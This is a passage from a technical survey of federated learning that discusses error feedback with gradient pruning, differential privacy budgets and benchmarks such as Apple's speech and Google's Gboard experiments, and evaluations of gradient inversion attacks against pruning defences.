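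Li and Li proved that, over long runs, federated averaging with error feedback converges at the same rate as uncompressed training, even when clients' data differ. If all clients take part, the average squared length of the gradient falls in proportion to 1/√T, and adding clients or local steps speeds up convergence as it does without compression. Beznosikov and colleagues proved a rate for strongly convex losses in which the error from differences between clients is multiplied by d/k, which is 100 at p = 0.99.

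With a fixed step size, error feedback may also fail to reach the exact solution. Clients whose data differ still have nonzero gradients at the best shared point, so their residuals keep growing and shrinking, and the model circles the solution at a distance that depends on the step size. Gorbunov and colleagues removed this error by having each client also store an estimate of its own gradient and subtract it before compressing. Their method reaches the exact solution of convex problems with a fixed step size if clients compute gradients on all their data.

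### Clients that rarely return

A residual is useful only if the client takes part again and sends it. If the server selects 1% of clients in each round, a client waits about 100 rounds on average before it takes part again. By then, the server has replaced the model that produced the residual, and adding the residual pushes the current model in a direction that suited the old one.

Li and Li call this delayed error compensation. When m of N clients take part in each round, their error bound is √(N/m) times worse than the best rate for uncompressed training. At 1% participation the factor is ten, and because the bound shrinks only as 1/√T over T rounds, reaching the same error bound takes a hundred times as many rounds. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so actual training may slow down much less. Still, it suggests that error feedback for pruning, like Clip21-SGD2M, suits hospitals,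 which can usually all take part in every round, better than phones.

Some staleness remains even when every client takes part. A client computes its gradient at the model it received, but the server's next step also includes old residuals, so the gradient does not quite fit the resulting model. *SA-PEF* (Redie, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) reduces this mismatch by having each client apply part of its residual to its local model before training and carry the rest forward as usual.

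Redie and colleagues prove that this makes the residual shrink faster, but their comparison is unfair to ordinary error feedback. They give it a shrinkage factor of 2p, which is greater than 1 at every pruning ratio they tested and would mean that residuals grow. As shown above, residuals stay bounded for any p below 1, so the 2p bound is loose.

*Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) describes a different approach, a variant of error feedback that works like Clip21 but uses compression instead of clipping and includes only the selected clients in each round. The absent clients' stored gradient estimates also grow stale, but there is no backlog of old updates to send.

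### Accuracy with and without error feedback

Redie and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with networks of 9 to 34 layers. They divided the images among 100 clients, in some runs very unevenly by class, and trained for 200 rounds with five local steps per round. Clients kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the entries. Training that started from a partly corrected model reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds than ordinary error feedback, and the gap was widest when clients kept 1% and had very different data.

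In a separate test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under those hard conditions, with 10% of clients in each round, Redie and colleagues varied the share of the residual that clients applied in advance. Shares of 0 to 30% gave slower training and lower final accuracy, while shares of 60 to 90% did about equally well. Applying the whole residual sped up the early rounds, but accuracy then levelled off slightly lower. Ordinary error feedback, which applies none in advance, therefore left some accuracy unrecovered within 200 rounds, though in theory it catches up eventually. They did not run pruning without error feedback, so their results do not measure how much accuracy the residuals save.

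*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) compares ways of choosing which entries to keep. Accuracy passed 90% within 10 rounds when clients kept their largest entries, but had reached only about 70% after 45 rounds when they kept the same number of random entries. The clients did not clip their updates or add noise. The gap is roughly what one would expect from the share of the update's squared length that each method keeps, and it shows that plain top-k pruning can train quickly despite its bias.

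*FedSparQ* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, methods with random or fixed pruning lost more accuracy than its own method, which combines an adaptive pruning threshold with error feedback. The paper credits both parts, but the comparison changes them together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The clearest failure without error feedback comes from sign compression, rather than pruning. Li and Li trained a small network on MNIST digits with 200 clients whose data differed. Each client replaced every entry of its update with the entry's sign, multiplied by the average magnitude in its layer. Without error feedback, accuracy fell far below that of uncompressed training. With it, their compressed methods matched uncompressed training. Sign compression keeps some information from every entry, while top-k pruning deletes most entries, so pruning without error feedback may not reduce accuracy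 by the same amount.

Error feedback does not always restore full speed. Sahu and colleagues trained a logistic regression model with 6,000 parameters on 20 machines. Each machine sent only about ten entries per step, or 0.17%, and kept the rest as a residual. Training was much slower than without compression because large residuals built up during the first 500 steps. When the machines instead sent every entry whose magnitude exceeded a fixed threshold, while sending the same total amount of data, training was as fast as without compression. Sending a fixed number of entries per step transmits too little early on, when many entries are large. A fixed threshold has a drawback for privacy, though, because clients prune least when their gradients are longest.

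Results for larger networks are mixed. Sahu and colleagues cite one study in which pruning lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.5%, and another in which a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy on ImageNet under much heavier compression, after a carefully tuned warm-up phase.

### What the residuals give away

Pruning protects data only by withholding entries, and error feedback sends many of those entries later. In the table above, client 1 withholds −4.5 for parameter 3 in each of rounds 1 and 2, then sends −13.5 in round 3, the sum of all three rounds. After six rounds, the server has received all of the client's updates for parameter 3 and all but part of its updates for the other two parameters.

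An attacker who collects several messages therefore learns much more than one pruned update would reveal. Each late entry is a sum over several rounds, which makes it harder to match to a particular batch of data. But summing gives little protection to a client with few examples, because the client keeps reusing them. If the model changes slowly, the sums are then close to multiples of a single gradient, as they are in the table. Testing an attack on only one pruned update can therefore overstate how well pruning protects a client that uses error feedback.

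### Pruning before adding noise

Clients can combine pruning with differential privacy. If all of them prune to the same k entries, the server needs to add noise only to those, just as when clients train only some of the parameters. The length of the noise falls to

zC√k/m = √(1 − p) · zC√d/m

At p = 0.99 the noise is a tenth as long.

The shared choice of entries, or mask, must not depend on private data unless the clients or the server count the resulting privacy loss against the privacy budget. If each client chose its own k largest entries, their positions would reveal something about its data, and the server would have to add noise to all d parameters to hide those positions.

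Shorter noise helps only if the mask keeps enough of the signal. Let r be the share of the signal's squared length that the mask keeps, and let ρ be the squared ratio of noise length to signal length before masking. If masking shrinks the clients' own updates by the same proportion, C can fall by a factor of √r as well. The earlier bound on progress per round then changes by a factor of

r(1 + ρ)/(1 + (1 − p)ρ)

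The table gives this factor at p = 0.9 for a signal of length 1. A random mask preserves 10% of the squared length on average, while a mask that keeps the largest entries preserves 44% if the entries are normally distributed.

| Mask | 100 clients (noise ten times the signal) | 10,000 clients (noise a tenth of the signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Largest entries | 4.0 | 0.44 |

In this calculation, a random mask never speeds up training, because it removes as much signal as noise. Compared with no mask, a good mask makes training about four times faster when noise dominates, but less than half as fast when it doesn't. A good mask breaks even when the noise vector is about 1.3 times as long as the signal vector.

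A good pruning mask would help most when the noise is large relative to the signal, but that is also when it is hardest to find. The server can reuse the noisy averages of earlier rounds without further privacy loss, but with 100 clients the noise in each entry is about ten times the signal, so the largest entries of one noisy average are large mostly by chance. The server would have to average about 100 rounds for the signal to match the noise, and the gradient would have to stay much the same throughout. Public data could supply a mask without privacy loss if it resembled the clients' data.

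Unlike the separate masks in the divergence example, a shared mask cannot reverse the direction of the average gradient. All clients prune the same entries, so the server gets the same result as if it had averaged the full gradients and then pruned the average. In that example, any shared mask that keeps one entry gives the correct average gradient for that parameter, 1.17t.

The bias comes from the parameters outside the mask. If the mask never changes, they stay at their starting values, which limits how low the loss can fall. Rotating the mask removes this limit. Ozfatura and colleagues note that the convergence guarantee for a shared mask requires the mask to include every parameter within some fixed number of rounds. At p = 0.9, cycling through ten non-overlapping masks would train each parameter once every ten rounds.

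Error feedback does not make up for the lost rounds. If clients save their updates to a parameter until that parameter is next sent, each entry they send can be ten times as large, and the norm of the masked message can be about √10 times that of one full update. The clipping threshold C must then rise by a factor of √10 to avoid clipping the message, which cancels the √10-fold reduction in noise from masking 90% of the entries.

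## Measuring accuracy at a stated privacy budget

To measure how much differential privacy reduces accuracy, researchers fix the privacy guarantee and then train the best model they can within it. Experiments are needed because the convergence bounds in the previous sections leave out constants that vary between networks, and the bound for DP-FedAvg ranked AlexNet and ResNet-18 in the wrong order.

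### The standard comparison

A fair test has four steps:

1. Fix the guarantee: ε, δ, the privacy unit (a client or a single example), and whether the noise is central, distributed or local.
2. Choose the number of rounds T, the cohort size m and the clipping norm C. Then use an accounting method to find the smallest noise multiplier z that keeps the whole run within the budget.
3. Train the private model and measure its accuracy on examples kept out of training, ideally over several runs, because the noise differs each time.
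4. Train the same network on the same clients without clipping or noise, and tune it just as carefully.

Accuracy loss is the difference in test accuracy between the non-private and private runs, in percentage points. Repeating the private run at several budgets gives a curve of accuracy against ε, which usually climbs steeply at small ε and then flattens. C and T must be tuned separately for each point, because their best values depend on how much noise the budget requires.

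The number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy shows how much privacy slows training, but it is a poor comparison when cohort sizes differ. In the 2017 next-word experiment, the private model needed only about a fifth more rounds than the non-private one, but each round used fifty times as many clients.

Comparisons often go wrong at the fourth step. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained their private models with the Adam optimiser at a step size of 0.001 and the ordinary model with plain SGD at 0.1, so the difference in rounds reflects the optimiser as well as the privacy. A weak baseline also makes the loss of accuracy from privacy look smaller. An undefended ResNet-18 reached 76.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,920 clients in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and 91.21% with three clients in Ren and Zhang's. A private model that comes close to the lower figure may still be much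 less accurate than the network can be.

### Why equal values of ε can mean different protection

The methods in two papers may protect people very differently even if both papers state ε = 4, for two reasons covered in earlier sections. A guarantee for one example is much weaker than a guarantee for everything a client holds, and local noise, unlike central noise, protects against the server.

The reported ε also depends on the choice of δ and the accounting method. The same run with μ = 1 has ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε ≈ 6.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. According to *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Ranaweera, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the widely used moments accountant gives only an upper limit on the privacy loss, whereas accountants based on the central limit theorem give an approximation that improves with the number of rounds. The upper limit can overstate the privacy loss, and the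 approximation can understate it.

Tuning runs also use up the privacy budget if they train on the same clients. If a team trains ten models at μ = 1 each and publishes the best one, counting only the winning run gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the ten runs together have μ = √10 and ε ≈ 18. Tighter accounting rules exist for releasing only the best of several models, but they still give a larger ε than a single run. The model without privacy has no such limit on tuning, so the two models are hard to tune equally in practice.

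Finally, the client population assumed in the privacy calculation may differ from the one that trained the model. Some researchers train on thousands of clients and then calculate the ε that the same training would have with millions. Others copy the same data to many simulated clients. Both practices appear in the experiments below.

### Separating clipping from noise

The total accuracy loss does not reveal how much of it comes from clipping and how much from noise. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in 2021 by training each network three times: with ordinary federated averaging, with clipping alone, and with clipping plus enough noise for client-level privacy at δ = 10⁻⁵. They set C to half the average update length, as in the clipping tests described earlier. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.5, with the data spread evenly over the clients:

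| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without defence | Points lost to clipping | Further points lost to noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 616,000 | 51.90% | 7.39 | 0.90 | 43.61% |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 66.01% | 4.83 | −0.18 | 61.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 76.36% | 0.53 | 5.15 | 70.68% |

The small network lost eight times as much accuracy to clipping as to noise, while ResNet-18 lost ten times as much to noise as to clipping. The small network would therefore gain more from a larger C or more similar updates, and ResNet-18 from less noise. The total losses alone, 8.29 and 5.68 points, don't show that the two networks need different remedies. ResNet-18 was still more accurate at the end because it started so far ahead.

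It had the lowest accuracy on the EMNIST digits, 91.59% even with a looser ε of 5, while MobileNetV2 reached 95.83% at ε = 1.5. Noise lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.62 points and AlexNet's by only 0.16, even though MobileNetV2 has fewer parameters, so size alone does not explain which networks suffer from noise. MobileNetV2 has 24 layers and AlexNet seven, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss can curve more sharply in deeper networks, which makes noise more harmful.

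How much of each network's accuracy loss comes from clipping and how much from noise depends on the clipping threshold C. A smaller C would have reduced the noise and increased the clipping bias. AlexNet's 0.18-point gain with added noise is probably random variation, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.

The stated ε also understates the privacy loss, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues chose C from a run on the raw updates of all clients and did not add noise to it. On CIFAR-10, they also gave each of the 1,920 clients 500 photographs from a set of 50,000, so 19 clients held each photograph on average. Hiding one client's contribution does little to protect a photograph that 18 others also hold. Under the simple rule for groups, which multiplies ε by the size of the group, ε for a single photograph is about 29 instead of 1.5.

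Later work confirms that noise and clipping do different kinds of damage, but it does not confirm that clipping always lowers accuracy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Mechanisms in Machine Learning* tests the two separately on an artificial dataset and reports that clipping was essential for stable training and that excessive noise lowered accuracy. In the speech experiments described next, clipping alone did no measurable harm.

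### Speech recognition with 34,753 speakers

Small image sets split among simulated clients are a poor model of real users. Speech recordings come already divided by speaker, and Pelikan, Azam and colleagues at Apple and Purdue University used them to build a more realistic benchmark in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023). They first trained a transformer with about 250 million parameters on a server, without privacy, using 100 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. They then continued with federated training on about 1,600 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, treating each of the 34,753 speakers as one client. Federated training ran for 2,006 rounds, with about 1,024 speakers in each.

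The measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The starting model had an error rate of 61.2% on Common Voice. Federated training without noise reduced it to 18.9%, close to the 17.8% from training on pooled data.

Clipping alone made no difference, even at C = 10⁻⁸, although the average update had a length of 0.7. At such a small C, clipping shortens practically every update to length C, as in the normalisation method of Das and colleagues. The server then applied LAMB, an optimiser that scales each layer's step to the size of its weights, so it did not matter that the average of the clipped updates was so short.

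At a fairly low noise level, the error rate initially rose to 31.1% because update lengths differed between parts of the network. Updates to the attention parameters, which let the model relate different parts of a recording, were about ten times shorter than updates to the normalisation layers, but both received the same amount of noise. Pelikan and colleagues therefore clipped each layer separately, with a threshold proportional to the square root of its number of parameters. The squares of the thresholds add up to C², so the whole update still has length at most C and needs no extra noise. Clipping by layer reduced the error rate to 20.4%, compared with 19.1% for the same method without noise. McMahan and colleagues had tried clipping by layer in 2017 on a much smaller recurrent network and found no significant improvement.

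The privacy guarantee is harder to interpret. With 34,753 speakers, the noise multiplier was only about 0.003 and ε was over 100 million, which guarantees nothing. Pelikan and colleagues then calculated ε for larger populations. The noise in the average is zC/m, so multiplying both z and m by 200 leaves it unchanged while making the guarantee much stronger. They assumed that the error rate would stay the same:

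| Assumed number of clients | Assumed cohort | Noise multiplier z | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | Word error rate in the small run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 51,200 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 28.2% |
| 3.5 million | 102,400 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 26.5% |
| 7.0 million | 204,800 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 23.7% |
| 69.5 million | 204,800 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 20.4% |

The last two rows give the main results, losses of 4.6 and 1.3 points against federated training without noise, and 5.9 and 2.6 points against training on pooled data. The table is a forecast for a company with millions of users. Its guarantees don't protect the speakers whose recordings trained the model, because every run had an ε above a million.

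The forecast could be too pessimistic, because Pelikan and colleagues limited local training to ten steps per round to reduce the simulation's computation, and they expect more steps to help. It could also be too optimistic, because millions of new speakers would bring accents, microphones and background noise that the 34,753 volunteers did not have.

### Google's keyboard models

Google's experiments with its Android keyboard, Gboard, partly test the assumption behind the speech forecast. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) compares training with 500 phones per round at z = 0.54 and with 6,500 phones at z = 7, which give nearly the same noise in the average. On several language tasks, the final accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger cohort. This supports scaling the cohort and z together by a factor of 13, but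 the speech forecast scales them by 50 to 200.

By 2023, Google had trained and deployed more than twenty keyboard models with client-level guarantees. The models are small recurrent networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters; some predict the next word, and others rank the words a person may be typing. At least 6,500 phones took part in each training round, and Google used correlated noise because it could not sample phones at random. The models' total ρ was between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 2.6 to 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A population of millions calls for a smaller δ, which makes ε larger. Since then, Google has required a differential privacy guarantee for every new neural language model in the keyboard.

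The privacy guarantees depend heavily on how long a phone waits between rounds. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes an earlier Spanish model for which phones could take part again after 24 hours. With that wait, at least 313 rounds separated two contributions from the same phone, whereas a perfect rotation through the 4.21 million phones would have separated them by about 647.

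The private form of adaptive clipping mentioned earlier sets C from noisy counts of clients' updates. By Xu and colleagues' formula, this raises the noise on the model by less than 0.01% in their standard setup. But changing C during training required restarting the correlated noise, which slightly weakened the privacy guarantee, and one German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. A fixed C did as well or slightly better, so they recommend adaptive clipping mainly for finding a good value of C to keep fixed in later runs.

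The figures for 2026 come from the system in which phones upload encrypted data to trusted hardware. Daly and colleagues compared it with the older system on an English model with a cohort of 6,500. To stay within a privacy budget of ρ = 0.232 over 5,000 rounds, the older system would have needed a noise multiplier of z = 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16. The new system needed less noise because the server had all 11.8 million uploads at hand and could schedule each one to be used at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a phone could take part up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart.

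The schedule also affects when to stop training. Three passes through 11.8 million uploads take about 5,450 rounds. One more round would use some people's data a fourth time, which would require a jump in the noise added throughout the run. Daly and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a number of rounds just short of such a jump.

They then tested the new model on users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. It had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use at the time, which lowers ε from about 5.1 to about 2.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Typing speed and the share of words that people changed stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. The experiment shows that people did not notice the stricter budget, but both models were private, so it does not measure the effect of privacy compared with a model trained without it.

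Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters in the new system, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a large language model. With the same C, z and cohort, the noise vector for 10 billion parameters is about 32 times as long as the one for 10 million. The difference is smaller when fine-tuning trains only a small fraction of the parameters, as it often does.

### Pretraining on public data

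Pretraining on public data leaves less to learn during private training. Xu and colleagues pretrained their keyboard models on C4, a collection of public web text, before private federated training. The British English model reached its target accuracy about 1,000 rounds sooner at the same noise multiplier. If each phone must wait 500 rounds between contributions, shortening a run from 3,000 to 2,000 rounds reduces the maximum number of contributions per phone from six to four. With independent noise, ρ is proportional to that number, so it falls by a third.

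Accuracy sometimes dropped in the first few private rounds, and more pretraining stopped improving the final model after a certain point, so Xu and colleagues used only half of C4. Fine-tuning also worked badly when the model shared one table of word vectors between input and output, a common way to save memory on phones. The researchers therefore switched to separate tables, which gives the model more parameters to protect.

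The pretraining data need not resemble the private data closely. In the speech experiments without noise, starting from a model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks gave better results on Common Voice than starting from one trained on a tenth of the Common Voice speakers. Pretraining also helped in French and German. Without pretraining, federated training could still compete with training on pooled data, but only with large enough cohorts. The experiments do not measure how much accuracy pretraining preserves under differential privacy, because all the private runs started from the pretrained model.

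The objection to this approach is that people described on a public web page may not have agreed to its use in training. Someone may have written about an illness on a forum with a few dozen readers, or had their address posted by another person. Pretraining on such text involves no clipping or noise, so the model can memorise it, and the stated ε covers only what people later typed on their phones. Although the text was already available to anyone who looked for it, a model can repeat it to people who never looked and can keep it after the author has deleted the page. The guarantee would be clearer if it stated which data it covers and which it does not.

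If the public data closely resemble the private data, a benchmark can show high accuracy at small ε even when the private phase contributed little. A fair comparison therefore also reports the pretrained model's accuracy before it sees any private data. The speech benchmark does this, and the drop in error rate from 61.2% to 20.4% shows that most of the final accuracy came from federated training.

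### Unlike data and unequal budgets

Heterogeneous data lower accuracy even without differential privacy. Pelikan and colleagues measured this by reassigning every recording to a random speaker, which makes the clients' data alike. The error rate fell in every setting they tried, though by less with larger cohorts. With differential privacy, clipping bias lowers accuracy further.

If the clients fall into distinct groups, one remedy is to train a separate model for each group. The server first has to work out which clients belong together, but the noise in their updates obscures the groups. In *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (2024), Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi had clients use all their data in a single batch in the first round. A larger batch reduces both the noise at each local step and the number of steps in one pass through the data, so at a given noise multiplier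 the variance falls with the cube of the batch size. Clients then go back to small batches, since large ones in every round would require a higher noise multiplier. The method suits hospitals with large datasets and sample-level privacy, and it improved accuracy in tests where clients did form distinct groups. However, each model learns from fewer clients.

Clients may also want different budgets. With local noise, those with the strictest budgets add the most noise, and their noise can dominate the average. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, and each adds noise with a standard deviation inversely proportional to its ε. If one client chooses ε = 0.1 and the rest choose ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is 3.3 times what it would be if all ten chose ε = 1.

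Xu and colleagues, a different team from Google's keyboard researchers, tested this with 100 clients, ten in each round, and sample-level budgets drawn at random between 0 and 1. Their method selects clients with strict budgets or little data less often, but never excludes anyone. They compared it with selection in proportion to the amount of data, and with selection of the clients that had the highest loss. The table gives test accuracy for the most uneven split of the data and for an even one:

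| Dataset and split | Selection by budget and data | Selection by data only | Selection by highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, even | 68.71% | 28.02% | 32.73% |
| MNIST digits, uneven | 67.63% | 14.92% | 18.55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 53.53% | 14.68% | 23.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 48.94% | 10.69% | 20.37% |

Guessing at random gives 10% on these tasks, so ordinary selection learned almost nothing on the uneven data. Xu and colleagues did not include a model without privacy, but even their best result is far below the 94% that Zhang and colleagues reached on similar digits with a plain two-layer network. Local noise with budgets below 1 and only 100 clients is a very hard setting. Xu and colleagues also tried looser budgets on CIFAR-10. When 30% of the clients had an ε near 0.5 and the rest near 10, their method beat the alternatives by about 10 points. When the two groups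 had an ε near 2 and near 8, it beat them by about 4.

Selecting clients by privacy budget raises average accuracy partly by using less data from people who choose strict privacy. Xu and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks for strict privacy because of a sensitive illness. If many patients with that illness do the same, the model trains on less of their data than of anyone else's and may be least accurate for them.

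### Losses that the average hides

Average accuracy can stay high while accuracy for a small group of clients falls sharply. Suppose a model without privacy is 90% accurate for everyone, and the private model is 88% accurate for 95% of clients and 60% accurate for the other 5%. Average accuracy falls by only 3.4 points, to 86.6%, but accuracy for the small group falls by 30 points.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and later work, report that such uneven losses occur even under loose privacy guarantees, and attribute the losses to clipping in DP-SGD. A model that fits most of the data usually fits unusual examples badly, so their gradients are long and clipping shortens them the most. Clipping put Client 3 at a disadvantage in the same way in the earlier example.

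Noise also affects small groups more. In a round of the keyboard system with 6,500 phones and z = 7, the noise in the sum of the updates has a standard deviation of 7C along any single direction. If all 6,500 updates pointed fully in that direction, they would add up to 6,500C, about 930 times the noise. If only 65 people type in a certain dialect, their updates can add up to at most 65C, about nine times the noise. But only part of each update concerns the dialect, and if that part is a tenth of the update's length, the signal is 6.5C, which is less than the noise.

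Some of this loss follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no algorithm can avoid it. A guarantee of ε for one client limits the joint influence of k clients to about kε. At ε = 0.1, ten clients who share a rare expression can make any particular result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. A model that reliably learned the expression from those ten clients, and would not have learned it without them, would break the guarantee.

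Speakers of less common languages face a similar problem in keyboard training, even with a model of their own. Xu and colleagues at Google estimated that the population for each language ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. With 6,500 phones per round, using every phone once before repeating any takes 123 rounds in the smallest population and about 2,550 in the largest. Over 3,000 rounds, a phone would take part up to 25 times in the smallest and up to twice in the largest. To give both the same guarantee, Google would have to add more noise, use fewer phones per round or stop earlier for the smaller language, any of which can lower accuracy.

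Which phones take part also affects the model. In the older Google system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during a Japanese model's 38 days of training, but only 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, so their owners had more influence on the model. In the newer system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data within about six days, and training used them all equally often. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

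Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal uneven losses, but this is difficult in federated learning because the server would need to know each client's group, which people may want to keep private. Clients could report results through secure aggregation with added noise, but the noise distorts the results most for the smallest groups. If each client reports whether the model got one test question right, and the total carries noise with a standard deviation of 10, the measured accuracy is off by about 0.01 percentage points for a group of 100,000 people and about 10 percentage points for a group of 100.

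## Measuring protection by trying to reconstruct the data

Gradient pruning does not provide an ε, so researchers measure its protection by attacking it. They train a model with the defence in place, run known attacks on the updates that clients send, and compare the reconstructed images or sentences with the originals. They often test noise the same way. This is because ε limits what an attacker could learn in the worst case, and a real attack may recover much less.

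### How the test works

1. The researchers pick a setting, such as p = 0.9, train a model with it and record the test accuracy.
2. They compute defended updates from a sample of training examples and give these to one or more attacks. The assumed attacker is usually an honest-but-curious server, which runs the training correctly but keeps every update it receives.
3. They score how closely each reconstruction matches the original.
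4. They repeat this for other settings and plot accuracy against the score.

One defence beats another if it gives higher accuracy at the same reconstruction score, but the score also depends on the attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) plots accuracy against reconstruction score for several defences. Under an attack from 2020, federated averaging with no defence appeared to give both high accuracy and high privacy, because that attack failed on batches of 16 larger photographs. Under the paper's new attack, the photographs were easy to recognise, and three published defences also looked much weaker. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 but reconstruction on ImageNet photographs, so no point on the plot describes a single trained model.

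### Scores for images and text

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the two images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, where higher means a closer match. Both can change a lot when an image shifts slightly or becomes a little brighter, even though a person would hardly notice.

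The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images. Suppose that a patch and its reconstruction have average brightness a and b, variances V_a and V_b, and covariance V_ab. Their similarity is

(2ab + c₁)(2V_ab + c₂) / ((a² + b² + c₁)(V_a + V_b + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable in dark or flat patches. The first bracket compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. SSIM averages this over all patches. It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

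Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds the original and reconstructed images to a neural network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ. It is 0 for identical images, so a low LPIPS, like a high SSIM, means that a lot has leaked.

The scores can rank defences differently. Ren and Zhang ran an attack called CI-Net on CIFAR-10 and reported SSIM along with a related score, FSIM, which compares edges and other features and also equals 1 for a perfect match. Soteria, a defence that alters the gradient of the network's last layer, had an SSIM of 0.41 and an FSIM of 0.99. Outpost, which combines noise with pruning, had an SSIM of 0.94 and an FSIM of 0.64. Lower scores mean better protection, so Soteria looks far better than Outpost on SSIM but far worse on FSIM.

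For text, exact recovery is the share of sentences that an attacker reconstructs word for word. Shrikanth and colleagues used this measure to get their 80.2%. ROUGE scores measure partial overlap. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Suppose the original is "Anna has diabetes and Tom has asthma" and the attacker recovers "Tom has diabetes and Anna has asthma". The attacker has learned both names and both illnesses, but exact recovery is zero. ROUGE-1 is 100% and ROUGE-2 is 83%, even though the diagnoses are swapped.

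### Pruning against the attacks of 2021

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They trained a ResNet-18 on the whole of CIFAR-10 at several pruning ratios and ran the strongest attack available to them on 50 of the images. The table gives LPIPS for updates computed from a single image and from a batch of 32, first as an average over the images and then for the image that the attack recovered best:

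| Pruning ratio p | Test accuracy | Single image, average | Single image, best recovered | Batch of 32, average | Batch of 32, best recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.37% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 93.01% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 90.57% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 88.61% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.999 | 83.58% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues suggested that pruning 70% of the entries (p = 0.7) was enough to protect the data. Huang and colleagues found that this barely reduced accuracy but gave almost no protection, and that images were still recognisable at p = 0.9. They concluded that pruning alone might need p = 0.999 or more, which lowers accuracy by about ten points. Combining pruning at p = 0.9 with a method that blends training images and flips the signs of random pixels gave a better result, with 86.10%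 accuracy and an average LPIPS of 0.73 on batches of 32.

The averages overstate the protection. For undefended batches of 32, the average LPIPS was 0.45, which suggests poor reconstructions, but the attack recovered one image with a score of 0.18. Poor reconstructions of the other 31 images do not protect the person in that one.

A test can also exaggerate the danger by giving an attack information that a real attacker might lack. Huang and colleagues gave the attack the correct labels and the batch's exact normalisation statistics, which are averages that many networks compute inside their layers. Clients need not send these statistics. Without them, the attack lost detail on small images, and its reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph was unrecognisable.

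### The same defence at a much higher cost

Pruning cost Huang and colleagues 0.4 points of accuracy at p = 0.7. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and their losses were much larger:

| Pruning ratio p | Points of accuracy lost | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.10% |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 78.32% |
| 0.6 | 11.8 | 72.27% |
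| 0.7 | 16.3 | 67.78% |
| 0.8 | 21.9 | 62.21% |

The amount removed from each gradient cannot explain the gap. If a gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, pruning the smallest half keeps about 93% of the squared length, and pruning the smallest 80% keeps about 65%. Huang and colleagues pruned 90% of entries (p = 0.9), which removes even more, and lost only 2.8 points of accuracy.

The training setups differ in several ways that matter more. Huang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, where a gradient entry that pruning deletes can grow until pruning keeps it. Zhou and Zhu used ten clients, five per round, and each client pruned its own gradients through three rounds of local training. The resulting errors need not cancel in the average, as the section on pruning explained, and Zhou and Zhu describe no error feedback to correct them. Their clients also had little data. Four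 fifths of the images went into pretraining the model, and each client held only eight images in the main attack experiments.

Zhou and Zhu were also studying a different task, federated unlearning, in which the server and clients remove the influence of data that someone has asked them to delete. They pruned during unlearning, so their figures may reflect a short repair of an existing model, with little time to recover what pruning removed.

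Ren and Zhang's three clients also pruned separately but lost only 1.55 points at p = 0.9, so separate pruning alone is not enough to cause losses this large. Those clients took only one local step per round, so repeated pruning on small local datasets is the more likely cause. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

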